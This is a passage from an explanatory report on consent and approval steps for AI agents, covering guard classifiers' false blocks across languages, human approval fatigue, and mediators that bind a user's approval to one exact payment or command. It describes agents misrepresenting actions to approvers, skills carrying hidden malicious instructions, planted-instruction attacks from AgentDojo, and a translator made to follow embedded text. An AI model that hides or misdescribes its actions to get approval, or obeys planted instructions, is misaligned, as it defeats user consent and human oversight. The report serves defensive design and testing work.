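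This is a sensible approach because it removes the shortcut instead of trying to correct for it later. The smaller version of the guard had an average false-block rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% on seven general tests. These are the developers' own results, and they don't show how much the balance between languages contributed. The guard checks only the user's prompt, not tool calls, so it couldn't compare an approved payment with the one about to run.

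Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results give some reason to think script matters. Swahili and Amharic are in the same category for how much digital text is available, but only Swahili uses the Latin alphabet. Nemotron 3.5's false-block rate rose by 5.0 points in Amharic and fell slightly in Swahili. Most of the other general-purpose models tested in both languages also blocked more safe actions in Amharic than in Swahili, though some of the differences were small. But Nemotron 3.5 did almost as badly in German as in Amharic, so script can't be the whole explanation.

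A filter can catch most harmful prompts and still block many harmless ones. In the joint exercise, the Canadian team ran Granite Guardian, a small model that flags harmful prompts, on the Telugu tasks. It flagged 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the data-leak prompts, and the team suggested that such a filter could make agents safer in Telugu. But many of the data-leak tasks began with a harmless request from an innocent user. If the team included those, the filter must have flagged many of them too. The team doesn't report a false-block rate, so it's unclear whether the filter detected harmful requests or flagged almost any Telugu prompt.

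False blocks can also affect the confirmation step. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after repeated blocks. If a guard often blocked harmless actions in Amharic, the same rule would give Amharic speakers more requests to approve than English speakers doing the same work. If those requests were in English, some Amharic speakers would be asked to approve requests they couldn't read.

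## What people read, hear and notice

A transcript doesn't show whether the user received a request for approval, understood it or paid attention to it. The model's text may be complete and accurate even if she saw only half of it, couldn't read it or tapped "approve" without looking.

### What reaches the user

Software usually changes a model's text before displaying it. For example, it turns formatting marks into headings and links, and may omit some of the raw text.

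Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, studied how skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a particular job, can hide instructions from the people who review them. A reviewer would see an ordinary guide to formatting code, but the model also received malicious instructions that the screen didn't display. Although the user had asked only for tidier code, both models tested proposed inspecting environment variables, which are settings that can contain secrets, and one also proposed reading sensitive files. When the researchers added defences, including an instruction to distrust skills, neither model proposed either action.

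The test covered a single task and included no success rates, so it doesn't show how often such instructions work. Even so, someone who approves the displayed version hasn't approved the parts she couldn't see. Wang and colleagues recommend letting people review exactly what the model will read, or removing the undisplayed parts first.

A confirmation request can go wrong in a similar way without any attacker. An assistant might write "Shall I pay the plumber 40 euros today and on the first of every month?" and the phone might cut the sentence off after "today". The user would think she was approving one payment, but the record would contain her "yes" to the monthly payments too. An authorization check based on the record would find nothing wrong unless the interface also reported which words it had displayed. The interface could also hold back the approval button until the whole request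 had been on the screen, although the user might scroll past the important part of a long one.

Speech has room for much less detail than text. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) examines a feature that let people share personal data with outside services by talking to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In Amazon's sample conversation, Alexa asks to share the user's name, location and phone number with a taxi service. The request takes about 20 seconds to say but leaves out who runs the service. If the user doesn't answer, Alexa asks again after eight seconds by default, which the researchers argue pressures the user to decide.

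A written record can label each line as coming from Amazon or from the taxi service, but the user hears no difference between the two. She may therefore trust a statement from the taxi service because she thinks Amazon made it.

In the sample conversation, the user has to say "I approve" before sharing her data, which is a good choice because people seldom say that while talking about something else. But when Alexa then offers to book the ride for 15 dollars, the user answers with an ordinary "yes". The payment would have benefited from the more distinctive phrase too.

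Seymour and colleagues present an argument and report no user test, so they don't show how often people misunderstood these requests. They suggest putting extra information on a screen and removing the time limit. Seymour, Coté and Such later consulted experts from universities, industry and the public sector for *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023). One of the main themes was asking people to make fewer consent decisions.

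### What the user understands

Medical research gives some idea of how much language matters to consent.

Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, studied healthy volunteers in London who preferred medical information in Bengali or Sylheti to English. The volunteers imagined that a friend or relative had myeloma, a blood cancer, and attended a simulated consultation with a doctor and an interpreter. The researchers randomly gave some volunteers the usual English consent form and others one with the text in both English and Bengali, then tested whether the volunteers understood that the treatment could prolong life but not cure the disease.

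Of the people given the English form, 16 of 46 (34.8%) understood this, compared with 27 of 45 (60.0%) given the bilingual form. Everyone had an interpreter, so the difference reflects only the effect of the written translation. A user alone with an agent has no interpreter and might do worse with a request in a language she reads poorly, although a payment of 40 euros is much easier to understand than cancer treatment.

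The volunteers had read a booklet in Bengali a week or two before the consultation, but only 19 of 121 (15.7%) understood the aim of the treatment from it. Those who read a professional translation did no better than those who read a machine translation, although the machine translation had 11 errors that changed the meaning and the professional translation had only one. One of the machine translation errors turned a statement about what the medicine does into an instruction to the patient to kill as many myeloma cells as possible.

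Translation errors may still be harmful. So few people understood either booklet that any benefit from a better translation would have been hard to detect. In a one-sentence payment request, a single error could change the amount or the payee.

If the assistant displayed its question in both Finnish and English, the user and anyone who later checked the record of her approval could read the same text. The user would still have to read it before answering.

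### Anthropic's test with one dangerous command

To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to give them something they ought to refuse.

Anthropic published a study of this kind in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.

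The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone refused 6. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
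| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the classifier to allow a command would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone and 143 for the person alone.

People also did worse on the commands the classifier missed, refusing only 5.2% of them, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of 6. Some commands probably looked less dangerous to both. This weakens the case for using a person as a backup, at least when that person knows no more about the project than the classifier does.

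The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same. The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who approved everything quickly may also have reached more prompts, which would exaggerate the effect.

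Fatigue can't fully explain why people missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83% of them even early on. If developers cut the number of prompts, people might pay a little more attention to each one, but on these figures most dangerous commands would still get through.

The result has other limits. Anthropic makes auto mode and published the study while announcing auto mode as the default, although a separate company ran the sessions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this study, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command.

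The study used written commands that the testers could see. It didn't test speech or a language they couldn't read, so it gives no estimate of how often an English speaker would approve a payment request in Finnish. She might approve it out of habit, or the unexpected Finnish might make her stop and look.

The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This is safer when it is practical, because it doesn't depend on a person or a classifier noticing the problem. It doesn't suit the plumber's customer, who wants an assistant that can reach her bank account.

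### Prompts that people approve or switch off

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 3%. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts without reading them.

The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. If 97 out of 100 commands were safe and useful, a user who read every one carefully would approve 97. The contrast with plans is more informative, because it shows that people using the same product do sometimes object. But people have more reasons to reject a plan, since it covers a whole job and a programmer may dislike the approach even if it is safe. The difference between 3% and 39% therefore can't measure how much less attention people pay to single prompts.

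Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Five percent of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent.

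These users may still care about safety, since some may work in an isolated environment where a mistake does little damage. But a confirmation step can't protect someone who has switched it off, and tests that count only the prompts people see will miss these users.

Programmers also report approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

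Nearly half of those surveyed (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. This is hard to compare with the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, because the people were different and a careful reader may still not recognise a dangerous command. The gap still suggests that developers shouldn't rely on users' own accounts of how carefully they read.

People may check one part of an agent's work carefully and not another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 64% of all the developers. One possible reason is that code stays on the screen to be read, while the effects of a command may never appear in the code.

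Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that warning people about the dangers would be enough, though it doesn't show that knowledge makes them careless.

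Consent forms outside computing have the same weakness. García-Álvarez and García-Sánchez (2024), in *Readability and Comprehension of Anesthesia Informed Consent Forms*, found that 44.2% of patients in a Spanish hospital chose not to read the form, mainly because they had had the same type of anaesthetic before. This shortcut is understandable, but a user who approves similar payments every week may take it too, and would then miss a change of payee.

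### People outside software

Programmers may recognise a dangerous command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who don't work in software, using plain descriptions of everyday actions. The participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day that included email and a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the participants' instructions.

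One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw (40.3%). Some of these approvals were reasonable, since people may be glad of help they didn't ask for. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, for example, and the rate falls to about 32% without that action. But 12 of the 34 people let the assistant read their private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

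Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11 on average, but having fewer didn't make them more careful, and they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

That comparison isn't entirely fair, because people in the second group saw only the actions their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of that group later. Still, it is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts always lead to better decisions. Participants also reported a high sense of control in every version of the test, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through.

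*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which followed 36 people as they oversaw agents, describes a similar gap between confidence and results. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. People who are asked an extra "Are you sure?" may therefore sincerely answer "yes" when they are wrong.

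People are even less likely to notice a problem when nothing directs them to look for it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of a compromised agent. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 8.6% of those who had seen a single warning at the start said yes or were unsure, compared with 20.0% of those who had a constant reminder and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

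The higher figures for reminders and alerts are encouraging but uncertain. The paper gives about 100 people per type of warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product would first have to detect the problem. All participants were fluent in English, and the study measured what they noticed, not whether they would have approved a particular action.

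### What a fuller request changes

A better request can help people who do read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests this with a problem that a short request can't reveal. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a short request gives the user no reason to object.

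The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of request. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request contained | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
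| The same facts, organised around the action's result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People made fewer dangerous mistakes as they received more information, but they also refused slightly more harmless actions. The last version seems to have helped further by connecting the facts for them, though the difference between it and the full log could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people did no better with it than with the log, approving 7 of 30 such actions with each.

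These volunteers refused about 57% of unsafe actions when they saw the exact details, and the people who decided on every action in Yan's study refused about 60%. In Anthropic's test, people refused under 14%. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason for the gap is how often requests were unsafe. Half the requests in the volunteers' study were unsafe, as were 7 of 18 in Yan's if every unrequested action counts as unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. People may look harder once they have found a few problems. Most requests in ordinary use are harmless, so Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to how carefully people normally check them.

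People also took about twice as long to judge the detailed requests as the short description. Half a minute is reasonable for a bank transfer, but at that rate 50 prompts would take 25 minutes. A developer could use detailed requests only for the few actions that are hard to undo.

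## Tying an approval to one exact action

A detailed approval request protects the user only if it describes the action that will run, and an agent that writes its own requests can describe it wrongly. Fixed code can write the request instead. For a payment, the code takes the payee and amount from the tool call, shows them where the agent can't alter them, and applies the user's reply only to that payment. Nobody then has to work out from the conversation what the user's "yes" meant.

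### Four conditions for consent

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls this property Consent Integrity. It depends on a mediator, a program outside the agent that receives every action before it runs. Weng sets four conditions:

1. Truthful rendering: the mediator describes the action by examining the action itself, not by repeating the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness: the description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether a deletion is permanent.
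3. Trusted path: the user reads the description and replies to it through a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
4. Binding to execution: her approval doesn't let any other action run.

A request can meet some of these conditions and fail others. "Pay 40 euros?" may be truthful, but it isn't faithful, because it leaves out the payee. A complete and accurate request is no use if the agent can press the button itself or change the amount after the user presses it.

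Weng adapts the conditions from an older principle for digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign". Someone who signs an electronic contract reads it on a screen, but her signature covers the underlying file. If the screen shows one price and the file contains another, she has signed for a price she never saw. Hardware wallets, small devices that approve cryptocurrency payments, solve this problem by showing the transaction details on their own screen, so malicious software on the owner's computer can't change what she reads.

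Agents make the problem harder because the program that describes the action may be the one under attack, and because the action may be hard to describe. A payment already has an amount and a payee, but a shell command may start a program whose effects nobody can predict from the command. Weng therefore sets a more realistic goal for the second condition. The mediator should report every danger it can identify and mark any action it can't classify as uninspectable or high-risk instead of presenting it as safe.

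### The 40-euro payment, field by field

Suppose the agent proposes the plumber's payment at nine o'clock. The mediator stores the details in a record and asks the user to approve it. The table shows that record next to one the agent submits after she says yes.

| Field | Record the user approves | Record the agent submits |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Payment | Payment |
| Payee | The plumber's account number | The plumber's account number |
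| Amount | 40.00 | 4000.00 |
| Currency | EUR | EUR |
| Expires | 09:05 | 09:05 |
| One-time number | 58213 | 58213 |

The mediator first puts the record into canonical form, which is a single agreed way of writing it. Otherwise, one program might write "40" and another "40.00", or they might list the fields in a different order. The mediator then calculates a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint of the record:

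*h* = SHA-256(*C*(*r*))

Here *r* is the record, *C* puts it into canonical form, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The same record always produces the same *h*, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records that produce the same *h*.

The user doesn't need to read the hash. The mediator fills in a fixed template in the language she has chosen, such as "Pay 40.00 euros to Hill Plumbing, account ending 471?", with one button to pay and one to refuse. If she taps the pay button, the mediator records that she approved only *h*.

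When the agent submits the record with 4000.00 in it, the mediator hashes the record, finds that the result differs from *h*, and refuses the payment. It would also refuse 39.00, because a hash doesn't show how large a change is. The surface check, which needs only a question about a payment and a "yes", would have allowed both.

The hash doesn't prevent every misuse of the approval. If the agent submits the original record twice, the hash matches both times, so the mediator also has to note that it has already used number 58213. It also has to check that the approval hasn't expired. *Approval Laundering* (2026) proposes that an approval also name the user or agent it belongs to and the session where it is valid. This matters when one agent hands work to another, because an accurate request doesn't determine which of them may use the approval.

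Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system called ASU that works much this way. Their mediator runs on a separate computer and sends the request to the user's phone. The phone signs the approval with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The mediator then runs the copy of the action it stored at the start. If the agent sends different details in the meantime, the mediator rejects them.

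Products can get canonical form wrong. Kodathala and colleagues found that a Microsoft toolkit with a similar design writes decimal numbers in the style of one programming language. Three of the five numbers they tried would have produced a different hash in software written in another language. This error is more an inconvenience than a danger, because it blocks legitimate actions and doesn't let wrong ones through.

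### Results from Weng's prototype

Weng built the parts that analyse an action, describe it and compare hashes. The main test used two public collections of shell commands compiled by other people. GTFOBins lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files, and tldr-pages gives examples of normal use. The percentages for the two kinds of prompt on abuse commands come from Weng's counts, and the 8.9% comes from subtraction.

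| Result | 1,330 abuse commands | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |

The prototype has a trust list of programs that it may allow without asking. All 133 abuse commands that passed silently used a program on this list. A shorter list would catch more of them but interrupt more ordinary work. Gaps in the list already cause most of the interruptions, since 83.4% of the ordinary commands were uninspectable only because their program wasn't on it. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through. Weng concludes that a mediator which examines only the command can adjust the balance between interruptions and missed abuse but can't avoid the trade-off.

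The prototype prompted the user for approval on 95.9% of ordinary commands and 90.0% of abuse commands. Users can therefore infer almost nothing about whether something is wrong from the presence of a prompt alone, and so many prompts would risk approval fatigue. Prompts that name a danger are more useful because they appeared over three times as often for abuse commands as for ordinary ones.

People would probably see fewer prompts in daily use than these figures suggest. The ordinary commands come from 6,503 tools, and most people use only a few of these tools. Some of the commands, such as those that delete files, should trigger a prompt anyway. Weng also reduced the prototype's silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by extending it to recognise more dangers, such as writing to files outside the project.

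A payment tool avoids much of this trade-off. Its fields are defined in advance, with one for the amount and another for the account, so the mediator can describe every payment accurately. The developer still has to decide which payments need a prompt, but that decision depends on risk, not on how well the software can parse a command.

Weng assumed two essential parts of the design without building them: the trusted path, which is the third condition, and a barrier that forces every action through the mediator, on which the first and fourth conditions depend. In a small demonstration, the prototype refused all three actions that changed after approval, but an agent with another route to the operating system could have avoided the check. The results are therefore good evidence of how well the prototype recognises dangerous commands, but weak evidence of how the complete design would perform.

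### Tests with a trusted display

Kodathala and colleagues built a trusted path and tested it by replaying 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for planted instructions. In each, the agent described the action the user wanted while requesting a different one. When the approval request contained the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded, even though the request appeared on a separate device. When the mediator wrote the request from the tool call, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the system's rules allowed without asking.

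These results come from a simulated approver that compared every detail with the user's task, which no person does reliably. The researchers also simulated an approver that accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. ASU shows this explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Attacks on the second approver succeeded 54% of the time with the box, the same as without a trusted display, and 5% of the time when the box was removed. Developers who adopt the design should probably leave out the agent's explanation, at least for payments, where the template already contains what the user needs.

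Fifteen language models acting as approvers refused 98% of attacks when they saw the trusted display and 30% when they saw only the agent's description. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text instead of real content. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the rate would have been about 2%. The study had no human approvers, so it didn't test how often people would notice a wrong payee.

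The separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted display on the agent's own computer, which is unsurprising because no test gave the attacker control of that display. The phone is worth having if an attacker might control the display, or if somebody may later need proof of the approval.

Many developers' tools don't yet bind approvals in this way. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three resisted every attempt to change an action after approval, one resisted some, and four let a different action run. Some tools also don't show users exactly what they are approving. In a test of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the user would have seen the same request for a payment of 10 to one account as for a payment of 10,000 to another. The test accepted both requests, and both payments ran.

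### Rules for banks and online services

EU law already requires a similar link for many online payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank that applies strong customer authentication, a form of multi-factor authentication, must produce an authentication code that it accepts only once. For remote payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking:

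- the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee
- the code must be specific to both
- the bank must accept it only for the amount and payee she agreed to
- any change to either must invalidate the code.

Article 5 also requires the bank to protect the information it displays to the payer, which resembles Weng's trusted path. The law doesn't require a particular technology. Its recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods. The European Banking Authority (EBA) adds that the payer's device doesn't have to calculate the code.

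The plumber's 40 euros are over the 30-euro limit of the exemption for small remote payments. But the bank may still skip strong authentication if the user has put the plumber on a list of trusted payees, or if it analyses the payment and finds a low risk of fraud. An agent can't simply add a stranger to the list, because changing it requires strong authentication. Once the plumber is on the list, though, the bank may let an agent with access to the user's account pay him the wrong amount without a new code. A developer who wants the user to approve every payment therefore can't rely on the bank alone.

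The amount and payee cover most of what matters in a simple payment, but other actions require more detail. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, 20% of attacks succeeded when the approval request showed only the amount and payee, compared with 6% when it showed everything. The shorter request left out the text of an email and any additional recipients.

The payee's name can also be misleading, because the money goes to an account number. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a check that the name and account match since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). New EU payment rules would extend this check to all credit transfers. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, and most of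 the rules won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. A mediator could use such a check to confirm that "Hill Plumbing" in the template is the name on the account. The check would also help if a false message had persuaded the user that the plumber had changed banks.

Online services have a comparable standard. OAuth is a common system for giving one program limited access to a user's account on another. Its original permissions are broad, such as permission to read a profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a structured object that can describe a single payment, including the amount, the currency, and the payee's name and account. The server that controls access uses this object to ask for the user's consent, and enforces her decision together with the server that makes the payment. The server that controls access must reject any request containing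 a field it doesn't recognise.

The standard has no general method for deciding whether a new request exceeds what the user has already approved. Permission to write to a file may include permission to read it in one service but not in another, so each service needs its own rules. Approval for an exact payment is easier to check, because the server can refuse any request that differs from it.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

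Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these ideas to shopping agents. The agent prepares two documents called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, and has them signed through a "Trusted Surface". AP2's glossary describes this as a secure interface that isn't an agent and that shows the user what she is authorizing. The specification also requires the parties to validate mandates with deterministic code, even if they otherwise use a language model.

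The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shops, also protects the terms of the sale. In UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the merchant signs the checkout details first, and the user's mandate then covers both those details and the merchant's signature. The shopping platform must verify that signature before showing the user the purchase, and the merchant must refuse to complete a sale that lacks a mandate. If a dispute follows, both sides have a record of the same terms.

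Kodathala and colleagues found AP2's binding strong but its sample display weaker. The display shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the mandate identifies the payee by a separate code. Two merchants could therefore look the same to the user. The fault is in the sample software, but developers often copy samples. The specification already calls for a trusted display.

Card companies are working on approvals that cover a range of purchases. American Express published a framework in October 2026 in which the customer approves limits, such as a merchant and a maximum budget, and the payment system checks the purchase against them. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026) reports that no live service used it yet. Mastercard has gone further. An agent bought a real cup of coffee on instructions the customer had recorded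 in advance, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for companies to look up what a customer authorized an agent to do.

Spending limits are useful when nobody knows the final price. If the user allows up to 50 euros for the plumber, the agent can pay his bill of 40 without asking again. But it can also pay 50 if it misreads the bill or follows a planted instruction. The software also has to keep a running total, or two payments of 40 euros could each pass. Some instructions are too vague to enforce. American Express warns that its planned protection against agents' mistakes may not cover requests for the "best" product, because nobody can verify what the customer meant.

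ASU offers a comparable option, "allow similar", which fixes the payee but lets the amount vary up to a cap. In a simulated attack that tried to reuse an approval for a different recipient, its effect depended on the approver. With an approver who sometimes overlooked details, it cut the attack's success rate from 20% to 0%, because the system itself rejected the new recipient. With a careless approver, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one thoughtless tap also approved later actions. An exact approval is the safer default for someone who approves requests out of habit.

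### A request in the user's own language

With a fixed template, the agent no longer chooses the language of the request and can't hide the request in friendly talk. Even if the agent chats to the English speaker in Finnish, the request for the plumber's 40 euros appears in English, and a "yes" in the chat doesn't count as approval. Neither Weng nor Kodathala and colleagues tested language switching, so this protection is inferred from the design and still needs a trial with real users.

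The mediator also has to control the language setting. If the agent could change it to Finnish, the template would appear in Finnish and the protection would be gone. A sensible rule is to require approval for any change of language, and to request that approval in the old language.

A payment tool needs only a few template sentences, so a professional can translate them in advance and a second person can check them. Numbers also need care, because "1.500 euros" means fifteen hundred euros to a German reader but may mean one and a half to an English reader. The record should store the amount in one standard form, and the template should display it in the format the user is used to.

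Templates help much less with text the agent has written. Suppose a user wants to rent a cottage in Finland and asks the assistant to message the owner, who reads only Finnish. The approval request asks in English, "Send this message to the owner?", followed by four lines of Finnish. The hash ensures that the owner will receive exactly those lines, but the user can't tell whether they ask about the price or accept a booking for 900 euros. Weng promises only an accurate display and leaves comprehension out of scope, so this request could meet all four conditions without giving the user the information needed to decide.

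A machine translation below the Finnish would help her, but the mediator can't guarantee that it's accurate. Google moved Translate to Gemini models in late 2025, and The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that users then got it to follow instructions in a text instead of translating them. The report doesn't involve an agent or a payment, but a confirmation step that relied on such a translator would have the same weakness. Someone who influenced the Finnish message might also influence the English version the user relies on to check it. A translator that couldn't follow instructions would avoid this, but it could still make ordinary mistakes, as happened with the cancer booklets in London.

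The mediator can treat the message as Weng's prototype treats a program it can't analyse. The mediator can warn the user that the text is in Finnish and that it can't confirm the meaning, then show a translation clearly marked as unverified. People who regularly write in other languages would see this warning often and might stop reading it, so the mediator should show it only for languages the user hasn't said she can read.

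Where possible, a better remedy is to put the important facts in separate fields rather than in the message. If the assistant books the cottage through a tool with fields for the dates and the price, the template can show "Book for 900 euros?" in English. For an ordinary message, the assistant can send the user's own English text along with the Finnish. The owner can then compare the two if something seems odd, although the user still doesn't know exactly what the Finnish says.

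### When there is no screen

Weng considers the trusted path weakest in a plain text terminal on a shared machine, and strongest when the request goes through a separate channel, such as the user's phone. A voice assistant in a car or kitchen may have no screen for the mediator to use. Its loudspeaker has much the same problem as the terminal, because the mediator and the agent may sound alike, as Amazon and the taxi service did on Alexa.

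The simplest solution is to send the request to her phone. If she is cooking, the assistant can hold the plumber's payment until she next picks up the phone, since an hour's delay does no harm. This works less well when she wants something done immediately, such as unlocking a door while her hands are full.

If she has to approve by voice, the mediator could take over the loudspeaker and the microphone. It would mute the agent, read out the template in her chosen language, and start listening only after the last word. It could then ask her to repeat the amount and the payee, and compare her answer with the record. A "yes" to one of the agent's own questions wouldn't count, because the mediator wouldn't have asked it. This should prevent the kind of misplaced approval that SafeBreach demonstrated. The agent could still imitate the mediator's voice at other times. It would gain no approval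 that way, but it might mislead her about what she would hear next.

Some people can't use a phone as the trusted screen. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that under the coming EU rules, strong authentication must not depend solely on a smartphone, and banks must adapt it for more vulnerable customers. A small device with a speaker and a keypad could give a blind customer a trusted path without a display. If a developer can't offer anything like this, it is safer to limit the voice assistant to actions the user can easily undo.

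## How to test a confirmation step

Each study described so far covers only part of a confirmation step. The language studies tested models without real users, and the studies of people approving agents' actions didn't vary the language of the request. A developer therefore has to test the whole step, from the question to the payment, to find out whether it works.

The test can run in a sandbox, a copy of the product with no connection to real accounts. The sandbox's payment tool accepts the same calls as the real one but only logs them. The plumber, his account and the 40 euros are invented, so a wrong payment does no harm.

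Most trials can use a scripted user, a program that plays the person. These trials are inexpensive, and the developer knows what the "user" meant because it is in the script. But a program doesn't skim or mishear a request, so some trials need real people. The developer can give each person a short list of errands, such as paying the plumber 40 euros and moving a dentist's appointment, to know in advance what the person wants. Participants should agree to take part, and if knowing what the test measures would make them more careful, the developer should tell them afterwards.

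### Three kinds of error

Consent here means knowingly approving a particular action. An action without consent is one that runs when the user hasn't knowingly approved anything. A refused consent is a valid approval that the software doesn't act on. In a misattached consent, the user knowingly approves one action and the software runs another.

| What the user knowingly approved | What ran | Result |
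|---|---|---|
| 40 euros to the plumber | 40 euros to the plumber | Correct |
| Nothing | Nothing | Correct |
| Nothing | 40 euros to the plumber | Action without consent |
| 40 euros to the plumber | Nothing | Refused consent |
| 40 euros to the plumber | 4,000 euros to the plumber | Misattached consent |

Actions without consent and misattached consents both add to the miss rate, but the developer should count them separately because they need different remedies. Binding an approval to one exact tool call prevents the 4,000-euro payment, but it doesn't by itself help a user who said "yes" to a question she couldn't read.

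The miss rate should include only trials in which the software should have stopped the action. Suppose a developer tests a payment confirmation step in 900 trials with valid consent and 100 without, and the software wrongly pays in 20 of the 100. The miss rate is 20%. Dividing by all 1,000 trials would give 2% and make the step look ten times safer.

### What to log

To tell these errors apart, the developer needs four records from each trial with a real person: the tool call, the request as delivered, the reply, and the person's account of what they approved.

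The software should log the tool call when the agent proposes it and again when it runs, because the details may change in between. It should also save a screenshot or audio recording of the confirmation request, because the phone may have cut short the sentence the model wrote. The log should include the time of the reply, in case the user said "yes" before the question had finished.

These records still don't show what she thought she was approving. A researcher can ask her right after she replies, in her own language and before she learns what ran: "What did you just agree to, if anything?" An open question is better than "Did you approve the plumber's payment?", which reveals the answer. People who expect this question after every request will start reading more carefully, so the researcher should ask each person only once or twice, at unpredictable times.

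Anthropic's results for its 1,053 testers don't show how many of those who approved the dangerous command misjudged it and how many never read it. Clearer wording might help people who misjudged the command but would do little for those who didn't read it.

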